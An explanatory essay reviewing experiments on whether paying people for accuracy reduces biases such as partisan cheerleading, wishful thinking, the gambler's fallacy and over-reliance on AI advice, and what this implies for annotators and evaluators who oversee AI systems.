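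Annotators who must choose between two AI answers may do the same when they can't tell which is better. A paid "can't tell" option could reveal this, but it is hard to price. A blind guess is worth half the bonus on average, so the option has to pay more than half to attract anyone. If it pays 60% of the bonus, it also attracts people who are 55% sure, whose verdicts contain some information.

### Did the paid respondents believe their answers?

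Bullock and colleagues conclude that the apparent gulf between the parties' factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". On this reading, many partisans already knew the correct answers, or at least knew that they didn't know them, and payment led them to say so.

Sceptics can reply that paid respondents were guessing what the researchers would count as correct. The wording of the accuracy appeal makes this plausible. The researchers told people that the government collects a lot of economic statistics and that they wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. A Democrat who thought the official unemployment rate understated the problem could sensibly report the official rate while still believing the true one was higher. Well-informed people responded most to the incentives, but this doesn't settle the matter, since they are also the most likely to know the official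 figures.

A developer who only needs correct labels may not care whether annotators believe them, since a correct label is equally useful either way. Belief matters when the reference answer is wrong or disputed, because pay may then lead annotators to agree with the developer without changing their own views. It also matters when overseers make choices that the bonus doesn't directly reward, such as where to look for evidence.

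Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, paid people for correct answers but let them search for information before answering. Payment narrowed the factual gap between the parties only modestly, and it had no effect on partisan differences in where people looked. Someone who was only pretending to believe their party's version of events would have had good reason to consult a neutral source once money was at stake, so the results suggest that many people trusted the sources they chose. This may also help explain why payment narrowed the gap less than in the 2015 experiments, where respondents had to answer quickly from memory and could not look for support for their party's answer.

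Peterson cautioned, in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), that the divisions might shrink more on topics where being wrong has very serious consequences. COVID-19 seems to be such a topic. In a July 2020 survey, which the two researchers describe in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the virus even when wrong answers cost them money. The danger of the disease didn't clearly bring the parties together either. Partisan differences were smaller among people who worried about catching the virus, but larger among the elderly, who were at greater risk from it.

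Other experiments have found larger effects. When economists offered to pay people for accurate inflation forecasts, the gap between the parties shrank by about 70%, and the difference between their average forecasts was no longer statistically significant. Some differences in the spread of forecasts remained.

Psychologists have also paid Americans to judge whether political news headlines were true. In three experiments, pay reduced people's tendency to believe headlines that favoured their own party. In the third, which had about 900 participants, showing people a headline's source made no difference to this bias. Pay did less to help people tell true headlines from false ones. The gain was 0.20 standard deviations when people saw the source and 0.07 when they didn't, and neither gain was statistically significant. The accuracy appeal in 2008 also made people more even-handed without clearly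 making them better judges of the facts.

These experiments suggest that some partisan answers are expressive and others sincere, in proportions that vary with the topic and the experiment's design. A large change under pay shows that a person's first answer was not a firm conviction, but not that the person believes the paid answer.

### Seeing what one hopes to see

Wishful thinking is believing something because it would be comforting if true. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, studied it by giving people a simple visual task in which one of the two possible answers was bad news.

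In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam looked at a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. Before each round, they learned which direction was threatening. If the pattern tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer did not affect the shock, so the best way to earn money was to report the pattern they had seen. The threatening direction changed during the experiment, so a general habit of seeing left tilts could not explain the results.

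The researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. In three further experiments, they replaced the shock with a possible loss of money and tried two other tasks. In one, people saw eight patterns in a row and judged which way the series leaned overall. In the other, they saw 100 red and blue dots and had up to 40 seconds to say which colour was more common. The researchers offered each person both small and large bonuses.

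| Task | People | Threat | Bonus | Wishful thinking | Effect of the larger bonus on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern | 60 | Shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points | Not significant |
| One pattern | 221 | Losing money | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points | Not significant |
| Eight patterns | 426 | Losing money | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points | Not significant |
| Counting dots | 407 | Losing money | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points | Not significant overall |

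Across all four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. A bonus up to 200 times larger did not significantly reduce this difference in any experiment as a whole. People did care about the money, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was large. But they became more accurate only in the dot task, by about 1.6 points.

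Wishful thinking cost participants money. In the experiment where it was strongest, they were right about 60.3% of threatening patterns when the bonus was £8, compared with 71.2% of patterns in rounds without a possible loss. The difference cut their expected bonus by 87 pence, roughly what they could earn in ten minutes on the website where the researchers had recruited them.

Clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking much more than higher pay did. In the shock experiment, wishful thinking was about 2.4 points when the tilt was easy to see and about 8 points when it was hard to see. It was also greater for harder patterns in the other three experiments.

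### Why higher pay did so little

Engelmann and colleagues began with a standard economic model in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost. Suppose a person shades their belief towards the harmless pattern by an amount d. This relieves dread by σqZd, where Z is how bad the shock would be, q is its probability after a threatening pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from waiting for it. But the shading also lowers their expected bonus by (M/2)d², where M is the size of the bonus. It has a mental cost of λd² too, because people find it hard to ignore what they have seen, and λ is larger when the evidence is clearer. Comfort minus cost is greatest when

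d = σqZ / (M + 2λ).

The model's measure of wishful thinking is twice this amount, because shading lowers people's confidence in the right answer when the pattern is threatening and raises it when the pattern is harmless. A larger bonus increases M and clearer evidence increases λ, so both should reduce wishful thinking.

The second prediction held, but the first did not. This doesn't quite refute the formula, because if λ is much larger than M, even a bonus 200 times larger hardly changes the total. But Engelmann and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which people can deceive themselves without difficulty up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, but no further. In that case people aren't weighing comfort against money, and a bonus can help only by leading them to collect better evidence.

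In the dot task, participants could be nearly certain of the answer if they counted the dots. About 9% said they always counted, 38% sometimes did and 53% never did. Those who always counted took an average of 14.4 seconds per answer and got 88% right, compared with 3.1 seconds and 73% for those who never counted. The larger bonus significantly reduced wishful thinking among people who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. Those who always counted showed little wishful thinking with either bonus.

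The comparison between people who counted and those who didn't is weaker evidence than the main experiments, because people chose whether to count and those who did may have differed in other ways. But it fits the earlier results, since pay reduced the bias only among people who used the extra effort to see more accurately.

Most of the earlier research that Engelmann and colleagues review found that money does little to reduce bias. Payments of up to $50 did not correct American football fans' excessive optimism about their own team, and incentives did not make people less optimistic about bad events in their own lives. In one experiment, however, incentives reduced self-serving memory errors.

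Fear of a loss also seems to distort judgement more than hope of a gain. In a fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same possible earnings, but the researchers described the outcomes to half of them as losses from a starting sum and to the rest as gains. People in the loss group were 14 points less accurate on the patterns that brought bad news. In the gain group, the bias reversed, and people were about 5 points more accurate on the disappointing patterns, perhaps because the accuracy bonus for a correct answer would partly make up for the disappointment.

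Someone testing an AI system may be in a position like the loss group's. If the company has already announced a release date, evidence of dangerous behaviour could delay a release that the evaluator's colleagues, and perhaps the evaluator, are counting on. The comparison is loose, because evaluators have much longer than a fraction of a second and usually discuss what they find. But it suggests that an accuracy bonus would help most when an evaluator can run another few hundred tests, and least when the evaluator has to interpret a single ambiguous transcript.

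### Litigants who predicted a judge's award

Wishful thinking also affects people who have plenty of time and written evidence. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to one side and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Before negotiating, the students guessed how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded. Students who came close to the actual award of $30,560 earned money or points towards their course grade.

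The plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', even though both sides had read the same pages and had a reason to be accurate. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice the defendants'. These comparisons don't show how much the reward helped, because there was no unrewarded group, but they do show that a large bias can persist despite a reward for accuracy.

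The researchers reduced the gap with a writing exercise. They told half the students that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses. In this group, the average gap was only $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The instructions also mentioned that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect and higher than defendants expect, so each side learned which way to adjust its guess. Knowing the direction made paying for accuracy effective in the anchoring experiments, but it was probably not enough by itself here. In earlier work, the researchers had only told people about the bias, and it stayed the same size. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

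Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to people evaluating information selectively. In the original 1995 experiment with this lawsuit, which the three researchers ran with Colin Camerer, negotiations broke down more often when people already knew their side as they read the case. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory with largely similar results.

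Both findings suggest inexpensive changes to how companies evaluate AI systems. Evaluators could write down the best reasons to think a system is unsafe before giving their verdict. They could also read test results without knowing whether they came from the model their company hopes to release or from an older one. These steps may matter more inside a company than in a lawsuit, because everyone evaluating a model may hope it passes. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff and defendant hope for opposite results, so their errors partly offset each other.

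## Loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires

Most experiments that pay for accuracy recruit students or online workers, who answer unfamiliar questions for an hour. People who judge for a living make the same kind of decision hundreds or thousands of times, with their reputations at stake. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) looked for the same bias in US asylum judges, Indian loan officers and Major League Baseball umpires. The loan data are the most useful here because they come from an experiment that varied the officers' pay.

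### A bias that shows in the order of verdicts

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after a run of similar results, the opposite result is due. Someone who has just seen three heads in a row expects tails, although the odds haven't changed. A judge who has just granted two asylum claims may likewise expect the next one to be weak, and so see a borderline claim as weak.

Researchers can detect this bias even when they don't know which verdicts were right. If cases arrive in random order, a judge's last verdict shouldn't help to predict the next one, beyond what the judge's usual approval rate already predicts. Chen and colleagues estimated

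current decision = β₀ + β₁ × previous decision + controls,

where a decision is 1 for yes and 0 for no. β₁ is the difference between the chance of a yes after a yes and the chance of a yes after a no. It should be zero for an unbiased judge, and a negative value means that the judge alternates too much. If a is the overall share of yes decisions, the bias flips a share of verdicts equal to −2β₁a(1 − a).

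Asylum courts suit this test because they assign claims to judges at random, and judges hear them in order of arrival. Across 150,357 decisions, 357 judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial. But some judges grant or deny nearly every claim from certain countries, which leaves little room for the previous case to matter. When Chen and colleagues left those cases out and compared only claims of the same type on the same day, the gap grew to 3.3 points, enough to change about 1.6% of decisions. After two grants in a row, the next applicant's chance was 5.5 points lower than after two denials. The bias persists despite the high stakes for applicants, who may face prison or torture if they are sent home.

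Baseball umpires' calls can be checked against the right answer because cameras record where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire should call a strike if the pitch crossed a zone defined by the rules, and a ball if it missed. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike right after calling one. The gap was 3.5 points for pitches near the edge of the zone and 0.2 points for obvious ones. Wishful thinking in the striped-pattern experiments also shrank when the evidence was clear.

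Umpires alternated more after correct calls than after mistakes, so they were probably not doing it to make up for bad calls. Chen and colleagues could not rule out a contrast effect, in which an average case looks worse because it follows a strong one.

### Paying loan officers for approvals or for accuracy

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, ran the loan experiment with staff from several Indian banks, who typically had about ten years' experience. The officers read real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed. Each session had six files in random order, usually four good loans and two bad ones. A loan counted as good if the lender had approved it and the borrower had kept up the payments. One of the bad loans had defaulted, and the lender had rejected the other. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicant would have repaid,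 so the reference answer for about one file in six was only the judgment of another bank employee.

The experimenters randomly assigned one of three pay schemes for each session. The first paid officers for every approval, and the other two paid them for approving good loans and avoiding bad ones. Twenty rupees was worth about 45 US cents, and average earnings were about one and a half times the typical officer's hourly wage. Chen and colleagues analysed 9,168 of the decisions:

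| | Approval bonus | Modest accuracy pay | High accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for approving a good loan | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 50 rupees |
| Pay for approving a bad loan | 20 rupees | 0 | −100 rupees |
| Pay for rejecting a loan | 0 | 10 rupees | 0 |
| Average time per file | 2.8 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Good loans approved | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| Bad loans approved | 72% | 61% | 55% |
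| Correct decisions | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| Effect of a previous approval, all officers | −8.1 points | −0.7 points | +1.0 points |
| Effect of a previous approval, moderate officers | −22.5 points | −5.3 points | −5.3 points |

With the approval bonus, officers were 8.1 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. With either kind of accuracy pay, this gap was indistinguishable from zero. Among moderate officers, who approved between 30% and 70% of loans in their other sessions under the same scheme, the gap fell from 22.5 points to about 5. In both groups, modest accuracy pay produced nearly all of the reduction, and stronger incentives made no clear difference. Camerer and Hogarth saw the same pattern in laboratory studies.

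This is the best evidence that pay can reduce a systematic bias in professionals, but it has several weaknesses. The difference between the schemes was only marginally significant across all officers. It was clearer among the moderate officers, but their 22.5-point figure is based on fewer than 350 decisions. Those officers were also unusual, because they kept rejecting loans even when every rejection cost them 20 rupees.

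The experiment also had no group without performance pay. Moving from the approval bonus to modest accuracy pay removed a reward for approving loans and added a reward for being right, and either change could have reduced the bias. An officer might have wanted the bonus but felt that a conscientious banker should reject one or two files in six. After rejecting one, the officer would feel free to approve the next, which would look like the gambler's fallacy. Chen and colleagues doubt that officers set themselves quotas, partly because they would expect accuracy pay to encourage quotas. But their main test for ruling out quotas worked only for the judges and umpires, not for the loan officers.

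Good and bad loans also really did tend to alternate, so an officer who noticed this would have been right to expect a change. In a session with four good loans and two bad ones, the next loan is good 60% of the time after a good one and 80% of the time after a bad one. But officers actually used this pattern less when they were paid for accuracy, whereas officers who had noticed it should have used it more.

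### Why less bias did not mean more correct decisions

Although the bias shrank, the officers were no more accurate. Accuracy pay made them stricter with good and bad loans alike. They judged 64 to 66% of the loans correctly, and since about 65% of the loans were good, an officer who approved every loan would have done as well.

Under the approval bonus, removing the bias could have raised accuracy by only about 0.8 percentage points. The bias flipped about 2.6% of decisions. Since officers were right about two-thirds of the time, roughly 66 of every 100 flipped decisions would otherwise have been right and 34 wrong, a net increase of about 32 errors. A developer who tracked only the share of correct verdicts would probably miss both the bias and its disappearance.

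Paying for accuracy seems to have worked by making loan officers rely more on the file, not by teaching them about chance. In Chen and colleagues' model, an officer's verdict combines an expectation formed before opening the file with the evidence inside it. The gambler's fallacy distorts the expectation, and careful reading reduces the expectation's influence by giving the evidence more weight. The timing data fit this account: a previous approval lowered the chance of another by about 13 percentage points when officers spent one minute on a file, but by only about 3 when they spent three minutes. Officers chose how long to read, so this is only a correlation.

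Effort could help more here than it did in Nairobi, because a loan file contains accounts, site reports and credit checks that a hurried officer can easily skip.

### What else the pay schemes changed

Cole and colleagues measured effort by counting how many sections of each file an officer opened. High accuracy pay raised the count by about 0.4 compared with modest accuracy pay, from an average of around five. In sessions where officers had to pay 3 rupees for each extra section, the increase was between 0.8 and 1.2. Officers on high accuracy pay were 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that later defaulted, and the loans they approved earned the lender $149 to $176 more on average. Profit can rise while the share of correct verdicts stays flat because a default costs a bank far more than rejecting a customer who would have repaid.

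These gains depended on prompt payment. When the experimenters paid the same rewards 90 days later, officers opened no more sections than they did with modest accuracy pay. Oversight schemes that delay bonuses until a later, more careful verdict could have the same problem.

Officers who were paid highly for accuracy also avoided loans that their colleagues disagreed about. That may suit a bank, which can find other borrowers. It would suit an AI developer less, because the outputs that reviewers disagree about are often the ones the developer most needs them to judge.

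The approval bonus affected opinions as well as decisions. Officers rated each applicant's credit risk on a 100-point scale. Those who earned money for approvals rated applicants as safer, even though the experimenters reminded officers that the ratings did not affect their pay. They may have read less and so found fewer problems, or wanted their ratings to match the approvals they planned to give. Cole and colleagues also suggest wishful thinking, since it is uncomfortable to approve a loan one believes is bad. A bank that looked only at the ratings would have thought its loans were safer than they were. Written risk assessments could similarly mislead an AI company whose evaluators benefit when a model passes.

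### Umpires under cameras

Monitoring can discourage bias without a bonus for accuracy, because people whose decisions are on record have a reputation to protect. In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) found that umpires called fewer strikes when the pitcher was of a different race or ethnicity, but mainly where the umpires' work received little scrutiny. In the 2007 version, they found the effect only in ballparks without computerised monitoring, at poorly attended games, and on pitches that could not end the batter's turn. According to SMU, a university that publicised the research, the pattern in unmonitored parks held for white, Hispanic and Black pitchers.

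Later researchers questioned the result. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, examined the 2007 version and was not convinced that the bias was widespread. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking* describes two academic papers that re-examined the question with millions of pitches, one covering 1997 to 2008 and the other 1989 to 2010. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how the answer can change with the data set, the period, the statistical model and the way researchers classify players' race. The original researchers also did not choose which parks had cameras, so those parks may have differed in other ways. The finding is best treated as a plausible example of monitoring reducing bias, not as a measurement of its effect.

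If it is right, cameras did more against racial bias than against the gambler's fallacy. Every major league ballpark had pitch-tracking cameras during the games Chen and colleagues studied, from 2008 to 2012, and umpires still alternated their calls too often. Umpires may be able to restrain a preference once they know someone is checking, but not an expectation they haven't noticed. The data can't confirm this because no unmonitored parks were left for comparison, and cameras may have reduced the alternation without ending it.

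Crowds may even have strengthened umpires' tendency to alternate their calls. The tendency was about 18% stronger at the best-attended games, though this difference was only marginally significant. It was also slightly stronger at moments that mattered more to the result. Chen and colleagues suggest that fans and commentators believe in the gambler's fallacy too, so an umpire who wants to look fair has a reason to alternate. An evaluator who has just failed three AI models in a row might feel the same pressure if their manager thinks three failures look harsh.

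### Experience, selection and feedback

Pay was the only one of these influences that anyone randomised. The evidence on experience is weaker, but it suggests that more experienced people were less biased in two of the groups. Asylum judges with less than eight years on the bench were 4.8 points less likely to grant a claim after a grant, compared with 1.6 points for their more experienced colleagues. When Chen and colleagues compared judges with their own earlier records, the effect also shrank with experience, from 5.5 points to about 1, which suggests that the most biased judges leaving early is not the only reason for the difference. Among loan officers, the link between bias and years in banking was only marginally significant.

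Choosing the right people may matter more than paying them more. With modest pay for accuracy, a loan officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened about 45% more sections than one at the 25th percentile. High pay for accuracy raised effort by only about 23%. But diligent people don't necessarily have good judgement, so a developer would need to test annotators for both.

None of these studies varied feedback, so they can't show how much it contributes, but the loan experiment suggests that practice without feedback does little to improve accuracy. Officers took part in up to 15 sessions without being told how any particular loan had turned out, and their share of correct decisions did not rise. Umpires hear the crowd's reaction immediately and can check the camera data after the game, whereas asylum judges may never learn whether an applicant's fear was justified. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi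 (2026) draw a similar contrast within the law in *Man and Machine*, between predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which can be checked against later events, and deciding whether a legal opinion is correct.

Most people who oversee AI systems are more like the asylum judges than the umpires. They make many similar decisions, so they could in principle learn from their mistakes, which the Nairobi students could not. But apart from occasional spot checks, annotators rarely find out whether the answer they preferred was the better one.

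Developers can shuffle the items separately for each annotator, which reduces the error from the gambler's fallacy without raising anyone's pay. If all annotators see the items in the same order, a run of good answers will make many of them too harsh on the next item, and averaging their verdicts won't remove the error. With separate orders, the harshness falls on different items for different annotators, so most of it averages out.

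## Bonuses for people who check AI answers

Unlike the loan officers, who had to read a file and make up their own minds, many people who oversee AI systems start with a verdict that another AI has drafted for them to approve or correct. This may lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong and their own judgement would have been better. A bonus for accuracy should help people who skip a tedious check more than people who check and still miss the mistake.

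### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a bonus on the task of checking AI answers, which AI companies need people to do. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked online workers whether each sentence was accurate. The reference answer was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

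The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average worker. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the workers' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the true gain may be a little smaller.

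Human judgement adds the most on these 280 sentences, so the researchers looked for ways to improve it there. They compared workers with no help to nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's output. Some saw only its search results, some also saw the quotations it had selected, and others saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence as well. One group saw AI-generated arguments for both verdicts.

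### What the bonus changed

Jain and colleagues repeated three of these conditions with new workers and a bonus equal to their hourly pay. To earn it, workers had to rate at least six sentences and get at least 80% of them right. These are the average scores on the 280 sentences:

| What workers saw | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
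| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of the differences between the columns is statistically significant. The bonus slowed workers by about the same amount in each condition, so they did respond to it. Given the margins of error, a gain of a few points is still possible.

Two of the comparisons are less reliable because the two assisted bonus groups worked a week after the unassisted bonus group and the groups without a bonus. The workers available in the later week may have been better or worse than the earlier ones.

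The bonus appeared to help unassisted workers only on sentences that the AI had got wrong, where they scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. This gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. These sentences were also harder for people, so extra effort may have had more room to help. Judging from the overall scores, workers offered the bonus did slightly worse on the sentences the AI had got right, at about 70% compared with 71%.

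Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, with or without the bonus. Without it, they correctly judged 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly but, based on their overall score, only about 45% of those it had misjudged. Workers with no help got 61% of the misjudged sentences right. Among workers who could earn the bonus, seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict still cut the odds of a correct answer on misjudged sentences by about two-thirds.

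One possible explanation is that workers who tried harder for the bonus turned to different evidence. Those without AI assistance had to search the web themselves. Those with a complete AI explanation could spend the extra time reading it, which would not help if the explanation was persuasive but wrong.

### Changing what workers see

Showing unassisted workers the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy by 6 points, while offering them the bonus instead raised it by 1.6 points. The quotations helped most when the AI's verdict was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy still rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, so there was no sign of over-reliance.

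Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference. Showing workers more of the AI's output also didn't make them more accurate overall. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped when they were right and hurt when they were wrong, which was about 40% of the time on these sentences.

A larger pool of workers used the search results and quotations, and combining their majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. Some of the workers had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

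Practice seems to have improved accuracy more than the bonus did. In a later round, unassisted workers from the same pool scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Once workers were this skilled, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. An AI assistant that helps new annotators may therefore no longer help them months later.

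### Mazes, where higher pay did help

Jain and colleagues had expected the bonus to reduce over-reliance because an earlier experiment had found that higher pay did so. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, which was correct about 80% of the time.

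In the pay experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes, 50 squares across. They earned 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Half of the participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while the others also saw its route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when pay for a correct answer rose fiftyfold, to 50 cents. Highlighting the route had an effect more than two and a half times as large on the same statistical scale, so in this experiment too, the change in display mattered more than the higher pay.

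In the other maze experiments, the form of the help mattered. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but in large ones it saved people a lot of searching, and over-reliance fell. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were tedious to follow and did not help. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

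### Why pay helped in one task and not the other

The size of the bonus probably doesn't explain the difference. The maze solvers received $4 for about 20 minutes' work and attempted about eight mazes at the higher rate, so they, like the fact-checkers, could roughly double their pay.

A better explanation is what people could achieve by checking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a simple model of the choice. A person who cares only about money and effort will accept the AI's answer when

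P(AI) ≥ P(self) − λ / (γ + β),

where P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, P(self) is the chance that the person would be right after working on the problem, λ is the cost of that work, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time, a person who works through the problem is right 75% of the time, and the effort feels like a loss of 2 cents. If a correct answer pays 10 cents and a wrong one costs nothing, the person will accept any answer that is at least 55% likely to be right, so they will defer to the AI even though they would be right more often themselves. If a correct answer pays 50 cents, the threshold rises to 71% and they will work through the problem. But if doing so would leave them right only 60% of the time, the same as the AI, no reward makes the effort worthwhile.

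The maze solvers were closer to the person in the first case, because anyone who patiently follows a highlighted route can see whether it goes through a wall. Fact-checkers have no test that conclusive. They have to find a source, decide whether to trust it and work out whether it supports the claim. Higher pay can make people look harder in both tasks, but they are far more likely to find the error in the maze.

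This explanation would be stronger if higher pay had helped more when the route was highlighted than when it wasn't. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the average effect of pay across both versions, which doesn't show whether it did.

Other differences between the experiments could also matter:

- **The payment rule.** Every correct maze earned money, but fact-checkers had to reach 80%. A fact-checker who is right 70% of the time and rates 14 sentences has about a 16% chance of reaching that target. Improving to 75% raises the chance only to 28%, so some may have thought the bonus was out of reach.
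- **The contrast in pay.** Each maze solver experienced both rates. They may have treated the 1-cent mazes as hardly worth the trouble, which would make the 50-cent rate look more effective than it would on its own.
- **The definition of over-reliance.** Vasconcelos and colleagues counted every wrong suggestion that people accepted, including those on mazes they would have failed anyway. Jain and colleagues counted only the harm compared with working alone. A bonus that makes people generally more careful could reduce over-reliance on the first measure but not on the second.

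The maze result also rests on few observations, since each person saw only about two wrong suggestions at each rate of pay.

Experiments with film trivia fall between these two results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people could ask an AI about small visual details in films, and its answers were almost always wrong. In the second experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 among people with nothing at stake, and their accuracy was 17% rather than 10%. People without access to the AI scored 28% unpaid and 33% paid. People with AI advice rated their confidence at about 75 out of 100 whether or not they were paid for accuracy, roughly twice the rating given by people without the AI.

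### Paying people to work without the AI

Holstein and colleagues propose a different bonus, which rewards people for getting the right answer themselves. In their model, a bonus of λ / P(self) exactly offsets the cost of effort. They tested the idea with 180 people who identified objects in 30 distorted photographs and could either accept an AI's answer or work alone. Everyone saw how confident the AI was, and the most anyone could earn was £1.80 under each of three schemes:

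| Scheme | Any correct answer | Extra for a correct answer without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy pay | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p where the AI's confidence was low |

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the combined performance of people and AI. The fixed bonus encouraged people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money, because it rewarded them for working alone even on images where the AI was more reliable.

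A targeted bonus works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, as it was for the DeepMind fact-checker. Reviewers must also be more accurate than the AI on the chosen items, so a bonus would help little if they can't judge the answers themselves. Bonuses become harder to design when the AI is nearly always right, because reviewers then have few errors to find.

### Knowing some answers and deferring on the rest

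Earlier research had suggested that ordinary people could supervise an AI just by talking to it. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than either the people or the model did alone. The team suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The gap was wider when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. If people succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have led to better answers.

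Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. This can work well. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and accepts the model's on the rest, where it is right 70% of the time, will score 79% without spotting a single error in the model's answers. But they will do no better than the model alone if it also correctly answers every question they know.

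The transcripts can't prove this explanation, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from a reading test in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time, so few of them could have already known the answers. Still, the original result is weak evidence that people can find errors in subjects they don't understand.

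### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

Recchia and colleagues then tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to spend several weeks answering 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers first estimated how likely each was to be right, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The researchers told them the AI was right most of the time but not always. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI tools.

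GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so accepting every answer would have scored 75%. After about 16 hours of research, the freelancers averaged 74%. Half of them had also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, and that half averaged 73%.

Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many freelancers wrote that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. One, unable to answer a legal question, felt there was "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

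People can reasonably become more confident after a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose someone is 75% sure of the AI's answer and knows that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time but never discredit a right one. If they find no problem, they should become 81% sure. But when the AI is wrong, three searches in ten will reduce their confidence to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%.

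The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they read too much into weak support. But they may also have trusted the AI too little at first, so that some increase was justified, or the easiest evidence to find online may have been misleading for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Neither explanation would make the result much more reassuring for someone who relies on such reviewers.

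The AI's suggestions for checking its answers were not very good either. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions for those 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

### What the freelancers were paid for

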